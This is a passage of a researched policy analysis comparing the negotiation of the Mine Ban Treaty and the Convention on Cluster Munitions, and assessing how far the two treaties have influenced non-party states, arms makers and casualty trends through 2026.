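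Norway was therefore funding the talks, much of the evidence and some of the lobbying, which is a fair reason to check the evidence closely. But the campaign did not simply follow Norway's lead. In October 2007 the campaign's coordinator, Thomas Nash, feared that the core group would let states keep supposedly reliable weapons, and he wrote to all seven of its governments to argue against it.

### Bringing in affected states

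Most of the governments that met in Oslo were Western, and many of the countries contaminated by cluster munitions did not belong to the CCW. The core group needed those countries, partly because a humanitarian treaty written without them would have looked odd.

Norway recruited governments to the new talks region by region. In September 2007 it used its events for the tenth anniversary of the Mine Ban Treaty to interest officials from mine-affected countries. Latin American governments met in Costa Rica the same month. In October, Serbia and the UN Development Programme hosted a conference in Belgrade for affected countries, which 22 attended. European governments met in Brussels at the end of the month.

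Attendance grew from 49 governments in Oslo to 68 in Lima and 138 in Vienna, where more than 50 were African. Many of the newcomers had no cluster munitions and saw no reason for anyone to keep them. This worried a group of about 15 states, mostly US allies, that called themselves "like-minded" and wanted to keep some of theirs. They complained that countries with no stake in the weapon and little knowledge of it would outnumber them.

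The countries that owned cluster munitions had a point that a ban would mainly constrain their own militaries. But countries with submunitions in their fields also had a stake, and they had usually had less say in earlier negotiations.

### What campaigners and governments each supplied

Axworthy told campaigners in Ottawa in 1996 that their arguments had brought governments to the conference, and that they now had to use the same arguments to get foreign ministers to sign.

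**Evidence.** Campaign groups, unlike most foreign ministries, had people in the places where the weapons had fallen. Shortly before the Lima conference, Handicap International published a survey that confirmed 13,306 cluster munition casualties worldwide, almost 98% of them civilians. It estimated that the true total was at least 55,000 and possibly as high as 100,000. Borrie notes that even the highest figure was far below the likely number of landmine victims. The survey therefore supported a case for prevention, since many countries still held cluster munitions they had never used.

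**Survivors.** Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer, lost both hands and both feet in 2000 when a US-made submunition exploded during clearance work. He spoke at a campaign event in Oslo the day before the 2007 conference. Handicap International later set up a program that gave survivors medical and psychological support so they could attend the meetings and lobby delegates themselves. Some campaigners worried that this would exploit survivors, so the organizers gave survivors a say in their roles. The few survivors who attended CCW meetings sat at the back and occasionally spoke at the end of a session.

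The landmine campaign had spent years building national branches in dozens of countries, but the Cluster Munition Coalition had few branches and less than two years to lobby governments at home. It concentrated on particular decision-makers and the press, and it borrowed people from the landmine campaign, which formally took up cluster munitions in December 2006. Some of the coalition's leaders also doubted that mass protest would work, after a million people marched in London in 2003 without stopping the Iraq war.

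Campaigners spoke in the conference sessions, commented on each article of the draft and talked to delegates between meetings. According to Human Rights Watch, which helped lead the coalition, campaigners had virtually the same status as states. But they could not formally propose wording during the final negotiations or take part in adopting the treaty.

The campaign also helped the core group by asking for more than the Oslo Declaration promised. In the spring of 2007 it began calling for a ban on cluster munitions without the declaration's qualifying phrase about unacceptable harm, which made the declaration look like a middle position.

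Governments could do things that campaigners could not. Only states can sign a treaty, and a foreign ministry will usually answer an invitation from another foreign ministry. The core group also provided experienced chairs. In Lima, France and several other countries tried to put the debate over definitions first on the agenda, ahead of victim assistance and clearance. Austria proposed moving the debate from the last morning to the afternoon of the middle day, and everyone accepted.

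### Accepting the aim before joining the talks

Both processes asked states to accept the goal before they could take part. For the landmine treaty, Canada set this condition in Ottawa and the core group set it again in Brussels. In the Oslo Process, states had to endorse the Wellington declaration before they could negotiate in Dublin. A government that refused could generally still attend as an observer.

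In the CCW, a state that opposed new rules could spend every session arguing that none were needed, and could block the others if it failed to persuade them. Under the new arrangement, it had to drop that argument to take part in the negotiations. Human Rights Watch says the resulting common purpose let participants concentrate on details early.

In June 2006 Britain told CCW members that existing law was adequate and that pressing for new law was counterproductive. Eight months later it accepted the Oslo Declaration, and with it the need for a new treaty by 2008. It still defended its M85 submunitions, but no longer argued that new rules were unnecessary.

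Self-selection still let in some states that wanted a weaker treaty. Britain, France and Germany all accepted the Oslo Declaration and then worked with the like-minded group to narrow the ban. The declaration's vague wording got them to sign, but it also left them room to do this. A more exact declaration would have made the later negotiations easier, but fewer states with cluster munitions would have taken part.

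### Choices for a government that wants to convene talks

A convenor has to decide how long to stay in the old forum. Canada and Norway both waited for a CCW review conference to produce a weak result. Waiting let cautious governments such as Ireland see that the CCW would not produce a strong agreement, and it gave Norway 25 governments to invite. It was also risky, because if CCW members had agreed in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, even slowly, Norway would have found it much harder to persuade anyone to leave. Norway reduced the risk by looking for partners before the conference and announcing its own talks before delegates had gone home.

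Leaving the CCW also helped those who wanted new rules get more from it. In November 2006 its members would agree only to more discussion. In June 2007 the United States said it would support negotiations there, and that November members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" in 2008. Borrie attributes the change to the Oslo Process. Some participants suspected that the United States mainly wanted to draw its allies back to the CCW, and Russia and China went along reluctantly.

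Organizers must also choose whether to set a deadline. Axworthy allowed 14 months for the landmine treaty, and Norway allowed just under two years for the cluster munition treaty. Both deadlines forced governments to decide, but they also rushed the organizers. Ireland was the obvious host for the second cluster munition conference but didn't think it could prepare one in a few months, so Peru hosted it instead. The campaign had no time to build national branches. Such a deadline suits a subject that governments have already discussed at length, as they had with both weapons.

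A convenor must also decide how many states to invite at the start. Canada and Norway each began with about 50 participants, enough to look serious, and didn't try to include everyone. They brought in more states once the goal and the date were fixed, so newcomers already knew the purpose of the process. Norway took a risk by including Britain, which made the talks more respectable to NATO governments but was also a capable opponent of a broad ban.

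### The case against leaving

The United States objected as soon as Norway made its announcement. Ronald Bettauer, who led the US delegation to the CCW, said that going outside it was "not healthy for the CCW" and would weaken humanitarian law. British diplomats were also angry. After years of deadlock, they had put together a compromise in less than five days, and they felt that Norway had undercut them.

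One concern was that there would be two sets of rules. States in both forums might then have two definitions of the same weapon, which would complicate their domestic laws. The other concern was that major users outside the Oslo Process, such as the United States and Russia, would face no new limits.

Norway replied that CCW members were free to continue their own discussions, and the Oslo Declaration committed states to work on the problem "in all relevant fora". UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called the two tracks "complementary and mutually reinforcing". The Red Cross asked delegates in Oslo not to argue about which forum was better. Borrie argued that CCW members' own failure to act was damaging the forum's credibility, and that pointing this out did no harm.

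Landmine law became divided, as feared, since some states follow only the looser CCW protocol while others follow the Mine Ban Treaty. This did not happen with cluster munitions because the CCW talks of 2008 failed.

The complaint about major users is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch notes that more than half of the countries with stockpiles took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of the countries that had produced or used cluster munitions. But these figures count countries, and the largest stockpiles belonged to states that stayed away. The best reply is that those states had not accepted any limits in the CCW either. In November 2007, a year after Norway left, Russia still told CCW members it was not sure the subject was ripe for negotiation.

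US allies in the like-minded group took part in the Oslo Process and also pressed for CCW negotiations, partly to have an alternative if the Oslo ban went further than they could accept.

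## Negotiating the text and handling allied objections

The final negotiations took less than three weeks in Oslo in September 1997 and two weeks in Dublin in May 2008. Both conferences started from a draft that the core group had already revised several times, and the hardest objections at both came from the United States or its allies.

### A vote that nobody called

The rules of the Oslo conference let delegates settle a disputed point by a two-thirds vote. Delegates adopted these rules by consensus at the opening, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997), so the United States, which was taking part, had not objected to them. The chairman, South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, never held a vote. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), Selebi and the diplomats who helped him judged where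 most delegations stood on a point and settled the text there.

The possibility of a vote still mattered. About a third of the 90 full participants were African, and they wanted an immediate ban without exceptions. Velin reports that there were enough of them to deny any concession to the United States a two-thirds majority. According to Rutherford, a state had to know that many others would support it before proposing to weaken the ban. Even so, delegations submitted at least 57 amendments.

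The rules of procedure in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document* (2008) required the president to seek general agreement first. If that failed, he could recommend a vote, and any substantive decision then needed the support of two-thirds of the states voting. The core group's January 2008 draft was the "basic proposal", and other states that wanted changes had to propose them as amendments.

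If all 107 participating states had voted, an amendment would have needed 72 votes to pass, and 36 votes would have defeated it. The like-minded group of US allies had about 15 members, too few to pass its own amendments or block anyone else's. The 34 African delegations were two votes short of blocking a proposal by themselves. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) suggests that the like-minded states were well aware of this. Three months earlier in Wellington, they had argued that their proposals should have the same standing as the draft, partly because they feared a vote.

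The majority had its own reason to avoid voting, since an outvoted government could refuse to sign, and the governments most likely to lose a vote were the ones with stockpiles. The president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, said he hoped for consensus but told delegates that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week, whatever happened. A government that held out could therefore expect the others to finish without it.

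### The five US demands in 1997

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference, the United States announced that it would participate fully. Its delegation brought five linked demands, which Rutherford describes as a take-it-or-leave-it package.

The demand with the strongest military argument was an exception for Korea. Seoul is 30 miles from the North Korean border, and the United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*. President Clinton called the mines along the border a key part of the South's defense. The exception would have applied to one peninsula, but granting it would have meant accepting that a serious enough threat justifies using mines, and other governments faced threats too. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use them in "exceptional situations", and Kuwait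 complained that the text ignored countries' security needs.

The second demand concerned American weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the anti-personnel mines protect the anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers. The Irish Times' *US rejects landmine treaty* counted three such systems. The draft already allowed anti-handling devices on anti-tank mines. The United States proposed to widen that term to include an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine, but how near was unclear. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Under the proposed wording, any army could have made its anti-personnel mines legal by laying a few anti-tank mines among them.

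The United States also wanted nine years to develop replacements before the ban took effect. The draft already gave members ten years after the treaty entered into force to clear mines in the ground, so The Spokesman-Review calculated that the US proposal could delay full compliance for as long as 19 years. Members had four years to destroy stockpiles, so by the same calculation the United States could have kept its stocks for 13 years. Japan also wanted states to be able to defer their obligations, so the United States might not have been the only one to use the delay.

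The fourth demand was a right to withdraw if attacked. This would have made the ban binding in peacetime, when armies have little use for mines, but let a state drop it once a war began. Delegates instead adopted a rule that can hold a member to the treaty until its war ends.

Finally, the United States asked for more intensive verification. This was the only demand that would have made the treaty stricter. Germany, which had argued for stronger checks since the spring, supported it. Mexico led the opposition to such checks.

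### Why the United States left

During the conference, the US delegation dropped its request for a permanent exception for Korea and asked instead for a nine-year deferral that would have let it keep mines stockpiled there, according to the Arms Control Association. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the US requests.

Canada tried to find a compromise. In a late-night telephone call, Prime Minister Jean Chrétien and President Clinton discussed dropping every US demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the governments most committed to a ban denounced the idea. Canada had launched the process, but it could not deliver the other participants' votes. Clinton also had little room to compromise. A Financial Times analysis, summarized by RFE/RL, reported that the nine-year offer had strained his relations with the heads of the armed services.

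On 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and the conference agreed. The next day its chief delegate, Eric Newsom, announced that he had not found any. RFE/RL (1997) reported that he was still asking for nine more years of mines in Korea and an exemption for certain types of mine. So the request for a nine-year delay had not replaced the request to exempt mixed systems, and the conference never had a formal offer of delay alone.

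Delegates then approved the text, and the United States withdrew. Velin writes that the Americans left rather than force a vote they knew they would lose. Clinton told reporters that he would not send soldiers abroad without making them as secure as possible, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (1997).

Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much beyond a US signature. China and Russia were not going to sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text for the United States would not have brought them in. Patrick Leahy, a US senator who wanted a ban, opposed his government's position because, he argued, a treaty meant to stigmatize a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations".

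### Pressure through allies in 2008

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not go to Dublin. The United States relied on its allies, many of whom took part. Borrie reports that American officials had been telling these governments privately that a treaty would make joint military operations harder. In April 2008 Richard Kidd, a State Department official, warned publicly that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty".

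On the third day of the conference another official, Stephen Mull, told journalists that the draft would stop American warships from joining treaty members in disaster relief, because most US military units stocked cluster munitions. The claim puzzled even officials from NATO countries, and Borrie thinks the exaggeration made it hard for anyone to take Mull seriously.

Delegates did take a narrower problem seriously. The draft forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty banned, and it required them to punish violations under their own criminal law. If a Canadian officer at an American-led headquarters helped plan an air campaign in which American pilots dropped cluster bombs, the officer might have broken Canadian law. Governments wanted an interoperability clause, which would let their forces fight alongside a non-party that still used the weapon.

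O'Ceallaigh gave the issue of joint operations to the Swiss ambassador Christine Schraner Burgener, who consulted fewer than 20 delegations because only some countries were much affected. Don MacKay, the New Zealander in charge of defining a cluster munition, held open meetings that campaigners and the Red Cross attended. Schraner Burgener's approach helped the lawyers agree on wording, but it left most governments out of drafting a provision that many of them already distrusted.

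Germany and seven other European states initially proposed changing Article 1, which contains the ban. During the first week, delegates moved instead toward a separate article on relations with non-parties.

### What Article 21 permits

Under the final version of Article 21, a member:

- must encourage non-parties to join, and make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions;
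- may take part in military operations with non-parties that might use them;
- may not use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself;
- may not "expressly" request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

Critics pointed out that the last restriction is narrow. A commander who calls for American air support expecting cluster bombs has not expressly requested them, and even an express request falls outside the restriction if the Americans choose the munition. The article also doesn't mention foreign stockpiles on a member's territory.

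On the last afternoon, the Cluster Munition Coalition asked O'Ceallaigh to spell out the ban on assistance more clearly. Canada refused further changes, and he left the text alone. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records that Austria doubted the wording was the best achievable. Côte d'Ivoire regretted that the text did not fully end "complicity" between members and non-parties.

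Canada later gave the critics more reason to worry. Its law implementing the treaty made exceptions for Canadians serving in combined operations where allies used cluster munitions. WFM Canada's *Canada disappoints on Cluster Munitions* reports strong criticism at a meeting of the treaty's members.

The best argument for the clause is that some governments would not have joined without it. Sabine Nolke, a Canadian foreign ministry official, told a parliamentary committee that Canada could not have signed or ratified the treaty without it, given the country's extensive security cooperation with the United States.

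The clause also kept the ban on a member's own use and added a duty to discourage use by others, which the Mine Ban Treaty lacks. The Red Cross told delegates that the provisions on non-parties showed a strong commitment to ending the use of cluster munitions by all states.

Supporters of the clause have more trouble explaining why the Mine Ban Treaty does not have one. That treaty has the same ban on assistance, and Canada, Britain and other NATO members joined it anyway. This may be partly because more American units carried cluster munitions than landmines, as Mull had said, so allied forces were more likely to be nearby when cluster munitions were used.

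### Britain changes its position

At the Dublin negotiations, Britain wanted to keep two types of cluster munition, the M85 artillery submunition and the M73, which Apache helicopters fire in rockets. It was also concerned about American bases on British territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The United States controlled these bases, but Britain was legally responsible for them and could be in breach of the treaty if they held cluster munitions. France and Germany did not have this problem, because France had no US bases and Germany had no legal jurisdiction over those on its soil.

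Britain therefore wanted the treaty to say that members could "host" non-parties that used or stored the weapon. Many delegations saw this as a way around the ban, and by early in the second week they clearly would not accept it.

Other governments were watching Britain closely. Human Rights Watch's *UK must stop clinging to cluster bombs* (2008) called it the largest user of cluster munitions attending the conference and the closest ally of the United States. On the opening day, several retired British generals wrote to The Times urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said he had asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess them. The British delegation in Dublin did not immediately change its position, and Garlasco, a Human Rights Watch military analyst who was there, described the British as "hard as stone".

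On the evening of Tuesday 27 May, Britain accepted a version of Article 21 that did not mention hosting. The same night, The Guardian reported that the government was preparing to scrap all its cluster bombs, and Gordon Brown confirmed it on Wednesday. According to *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (Colin Brown, 2008), the prime minister had overruled his defense chiefs.

The generals' letter had made it harder to defend the weapons on military grounds, and British newspapers were covering the talks closely. Under the conference rules, Britain could refuse to join but could not stop the others, and the Irish organizers had concluded that there would be a treaty with or without it. Britain still had some influence, because the organizers feared that other allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join if Britain stayed out. That helps explain why it got most of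 what it wanted on joint operations.

### Accepting the text as a package

On Wednesday O'Ceallaigh circulated a complete text and asked delegations to accept it as a whole. The like-minded states had lost the transition period in which they had hoped to keep using cluster munitions, and many African and Latin American states still opposed any exclusion from the definition. Zambia accepted the text on behalf of the African group but warned that the group would reconsider if anyone reopened it.

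The draft "encouraged" states to help clear cluster munitions they had used in the past, but Lebanon would not agree unless it said "strongly encouraged". O'Ceallaigh had just told campaigners that he would make no changes. He checked with the British, who got approval from London in two minutes, and waited until several delegations had endorsed the text. Then he announced a "minor correction" to Article 4, and no one objected.

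### No reservations and no essential members

Article 19 of each treaty forbids reservations, which would let a single state opt out of particular provisions. A government that needed an exception therefore had to negotiate it into the text, where every other member could use it too. The United States could not sign in 1997 with its own exemption for Korea, and Canada could not join in 2008 with its own exception for joint operations.

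Allowing reservations can bring in states with one specific difficulty, but if each member could exempt the mines or cluster munitions it most wanted to keep, the ban would cover mainly weapons that nobody wanted. Benin and Mexico, which spoke for Latin American and Caribbean states in Dublin, both singled out the prohibition on reservations for praise.

The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions needed 30. Each treaty took effect on the first day of the sixth month after the month in which the last required ratification arrived. Counting back from the dates of entry into force puts the fortieth ratification of the landmine treaty in September 1998, nine months after its signing ceremony, and the thirtieth ratification of the cluster munitions treaty in February 2010, 14 months after its signing ceremony.

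Neither treaty required any particular state to ratify before it could enter into force, so no major power could delay the bans by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did require this of 44 named states, and it was still not in force when delegates met in Dublin 12 years later. The drawback of having no such list is that 30 states with no cluster munitions could have brought the cluster munition convention into force without any weapons being destroyed.

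### Reports instead of inspectors

Germany and Mexico had the worst dispute of the Oslo conference, apart from those involving the United States, over verification. Germany wanted something with "sharper teeth" than self-reporting, in Velin's words. Mexico at first opposed any verification, partly on legal principle and partly because it thought checks would not work. The practical objection had some merit, because mines can be made without a large factory and are easy to smuggle and hide.

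Rutherford also attributes the light checks to the core group's wish to recruit as many countries as possible to make up for the major powers, which it expected to stay out. Intrusive inspections would have put some of those countries off. He also argues that cheating on a landmine ban does not threaten a country's survival the way cheating on a nuclear treaty might.

Under the compromise in Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a member with doubts about another's compliance sends it a question through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to a meeting of all members, which may vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice and can stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The drafters avoided the language of arms control, so the text calls the state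 receiving the mission "requested" rather than "inspected".

The cluster munition negotiators dropped the compulsory mission and asked for fuller reports instead, with 14 categories of information compared with nine in the landmine treaty. The new categories include help for victims and the money each member spends on its obligations. Other governments learn more about what a cooperative member is doing, but have less power over one that hides something.

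### A stricter text or more signatures

The negotiators wrote a strict ban with lenient verification, which made joining easy for governments willing to give up the weapons and very hard for those that wanted to keep some.

The best argument for a weaker text is that a treaty does the most good when it binds the states with the most weapons. Mull argued that the Oslo Process could not meet its humanitarian goal without the major producers and users. The Christian Science Monitor noted that in 1997 the countries that did not intend to sign held more than half the world's population. A British diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that the landmine treaty would have been stronger with the United States in it. A nine-year delay would have been a major concession, but when it ended, the United States would have been legally required to give up its mines in Korea.

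Those who preferred a strict text could reply that exceptions tend to last. Under both treaties, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, so a state that joined because of an exception could keep it indefinitely. The affected countries, whose support gave both processes much of their legitimacy, also wanted a ban without exceptions.

This argument works well against the exemption for mixed mine systems and the right to withdraw when attacked, neither of which had an end date. It is weaker against a fixed delay. If the United States had offered to accept everything else in return for a nine-year delay, refusing would have been much harder. But Newsom's final position still included the exemption for certain mines.

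The negotiators in Dublin had an easier choice. The allies' main remaining demand was for permission to operate beside a state that used cluster munitions, and the others could grant this without letting any member use the weapon. Canada's testimony on openparliament.ca suggests that this concession brought in at least one government that would otherwise have stayed out. It did not win over every ally, and Greece, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Turkey, all NATO members, attended the conference only as observers.

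## Measuring the effect on states that did not join

Supporters of strict treaties expected them to influence governments that refused to sign. They relied on stigma, the bad reputation attached to a weapon, which can affect states and companies that no treaty binds. The Mine Ban Treaty now places no obligations on any state outside it, because the Marshall Islands, the last country that had signed without ratifying, ratified in March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025).

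Stigma could change whether non-parties use, make or supply the weapons, and how they justify themselves. It can change some of these without changing the others. Abramson notes that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines after 1997, transferred none until 2024, and used them in one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. But it kept a stockpile and defended its right to use it.

Restraint also does not prove that the treaty worked. A government may drop a weapon because it is obsolete, or leave it in storage because the country is at peace. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the treaty, but it helps to know when it decided, what reasons it gave, and whether its army wanted the weapon at the time.

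### Adam Bower on treaties without the great powers

In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower studied the Mine Ban Treaty and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined. He looked at what states did and how they explained it, and argued that such treaties can change the general standard of acceptable conduct. A state that has not joined may then follow some of the rules and feel obliged to explain itself when it breaks them.

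On this view, excuses for using mines are evidence of stigma, because a government that considered mines ordinary weapons would have little reason to stress how rarely it used them or how quickly they deactivated.

But a government can easily offer an excuse and lay the mines anyway. Bower's book also came out five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States had spent most of the period he could study fighting insurgents, against whom minefields are of limited use, so that period was an easier test of the landmine treaty's influence than the years since.

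### US landmine policy

The United States restricted mines before the treaty existed. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2022), in a brief it has since updated, says that US mine transfers in 2024 broke a 32-year export ban. That dates the ban to 1992, the year the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began.

After refusing to sign the landmine treaty in 1997, President Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives to its mines. President George W. Bush dropped the goal in 2004, and US rules on landmines have changed repeatedly since.

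| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Bush | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere; long-lasting mines phased out by the end of 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside the Korean Peninsula; no transfers |
| 2024 | Biden | Mines sent to Ukraine as an exception |
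| 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |

In 2020 the White House said that Obama's limits on landmines could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. The European Union, whose members all belonged to the treaty at the time, replied that using mines was unacceptable anywhere and by anyone.

Biden restored the Korean limit but later made what officials called a "limited exception" to his own ban on transfers. In November 2024 his administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and it approved a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center. Ukraine was a member of the treaty and had promised never to acquire such mines. Supporters argued that these mines were safer because they destroyed themselves, an argument the treaty's negotiators had rejected in 1997. Abramson could not establish whether Trump continued the deliveries.

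### The Pentagon memo of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Pentagon's rules implementing Biden's policy and ordered a review. His memo, from what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025), describes mines as a "force multiplier" that can slow an enemy, steer it into American fire and protect defenders with fewer troops. An attached interim policy took effect at once:

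- the policy sets no geographic limits on use;
- combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region, can approve use in a major contingency or "other exceptional circumstances", and notify Hegseth afterwards;
- the armed services will destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

American forces still may not use persistent mines, which lack self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Every activated mine, including those that soldiers lay by hand, must still be designed to destroy itself within 30 days, which is stricter than the CCW protocol requires. Hegseth wrote several times of limiting the risk to non-combatants, but he did not mention the Mine Ban Treaty.

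The review was due to produce a new policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Under the memo, the interim policy applies until Hegseth signs a replacement.

In late March 2026, photographs from a residential area outside the Iranian city of Shiraz showed what experts identified as American anti-tank mines. This was apparently the first time US forces had used landmines in more than two decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iranian state television said several people were killed. CBS News could not independently verify the images (*U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*).

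Even if the photographs are genuine, they may not show a weapon that the treaty bans. The mines come from Gator, an air-dropped system that can scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The United States tried to exempt this kind of mix in 1997. Common Dreams quotes an analyst at the defense intelligence company Janes who saw no anti-personnel mines in the pictures but said they might not have been found. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asks which mines US forces used and where.

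### US policy on cluster munitions

In June 2008, less than three weeks after governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The timing suggests the treaty had some influence. But the Pentagon had chosen the standard that the Dublin negotiators rejected, and it dropped the promise in 2017, before the limit took effect. The last well-documented American use was a missile strike in Yemen in December 2009.

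In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, waiving a legal ban on exporting those with failure rates above 1%. Officials said the shells they were sending failed no more than 2.35% of the time. By October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven transfers, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. The administration was still answering the humanitarian objection, but it relied on the kind of test figure that the M85 study had discredited.

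The second Trump administration has gone further. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor. Only Russia also voted against it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. One company handling the transfer is from Bulgaria, which belongs to the convention and is therefore barred from helping with such transfers.

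It is uncertain whether the United States has used the weapon again. The United States, Israel or both were alleged to have used it in Iran in 2026, but the Monitor's researchers could not verify the allegations, one of them told The National (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

### Russia

Russia is the clearest case of a major power that the treaties did not restrain. Its forces laid mines in Chechnya in the early years of the Mine Ban Treaty and have used mines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine since 2022. Landmine Monitor has estimated Russia's stock of anti-personnel mines at 26.5 million, the largest in the world.

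Russia also still makes cluster munitions. According to Mines Action Canada, Russian forces used North Korean-made cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025.

Russian diplomats have said that they share the goal of a world without mines, while calling mines a legitimate means of defense. This may show some effect of stigma, but only on what Russia says.

### China

China's record looks better, but its army has not fought a major war since 1979, against Vietnam, so it has not faced the same test. There is no confirmed Chinese use of cluster munitions. China says it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and it has regularly voted for the UN resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, although it has not joined.

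Landmine Monitor long estimated that China had 110 million anti-personnel mines. China later said it had fewer than five million. If both figures were right, China cut its stockpile by more than all the treaty's members did combined. But the first was an outside estimate and nobody has checked the second, so the difference may mostly reflect a bad estimate.

China has not given up either weapon. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* lists it among 12 countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 found evidence of new Chinese production of cluster munitions. China's votes and its claims about exports fit Bower's argument, but they required little of China, and they don't show what its army would do in a war over Taiwan or on the Indian border.

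### Other non-parties

Ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first 15 years, all of them non-parties, according to UN News (2025). Five governments used them in the year to mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Iran repeatedly fired them into Israel and that Thailand used them against Cambodia in a border conflict.

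Landmine use fell for a time and has since risen. In some years in the 2000s, Landmine Monitor found only two or three governments laying anti-personnel mines. Its 2026 report names five governments: Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. It also found new use by armed groups in 12 countries, according to ABC News. These groups cannot join the treaty, and many build their own mines.

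Other non-parties accept the ban in principle. In December 2025, 25 states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions voted for the UN resolution supporting it. A vote is weaker evidence than conduct, but these governments evidently saw little to gain from defending the weapon in public.

### Pressure on companies and investors

In August 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them. Its CBU-105 bomb had warheads that searched for vehicles, like the weapons exempted in Dublin, but it released 40 warheads, far too many to qualify for the exemption. Textron cited falling orders and the growing difficulty of getting Washington's approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier the Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose forces had used the bombs in Yemen.

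Investors had also turned away from the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest in the world, had excluded Textron years before. About a dozen countries, including Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, have passed laws against investing in cluster munition producers. The convention doesn't mention investment, and its members disagree about whether the ban on assistance covers it.

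Textron's decision is some of the best evidence that stigma affected a state outside the treaty. The US government had not banned the weapon, but political opposition made it harder to sell. The investors' contribution is less clear, since Textron cited sales rather than its share price.

A government can also revive production by placing an order. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 found no new production in the United States itself, but found signs that the U.S. government plans to resume it.

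Investor pressure is also weakest where much of the production now takes place. The Monitor found new production in nine countries, including China, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, where state-owned arms makers have little need for foreign investors such as Norwegian shareholders.

### Casualties since 1999

Landmine Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force. The annual total fell below 4,000 in 2013, rose above 8,000 in 2016 as wars spread in the Middle East, and then fell again. There were 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

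MAG (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than the year before. At least 927 of these casualties were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the total, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which belongs to the convention. Submunitions left over from earlier attacks caused the other 117.

These totals say little about what the treaties achieved, for several reasons.

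A few wars dominate the casualty totals. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the Mine Ban Treaty, accounted for half of the mine and ordnance casualties in 2025. Myanmar's annual total rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. It then fell to 1,891.

**Casualties can rise when a war ends.** Syria's total rose by more than 50% in 2025, after the Assad government fell, because people returned to homes and fields that earlier fighting had contaminated.

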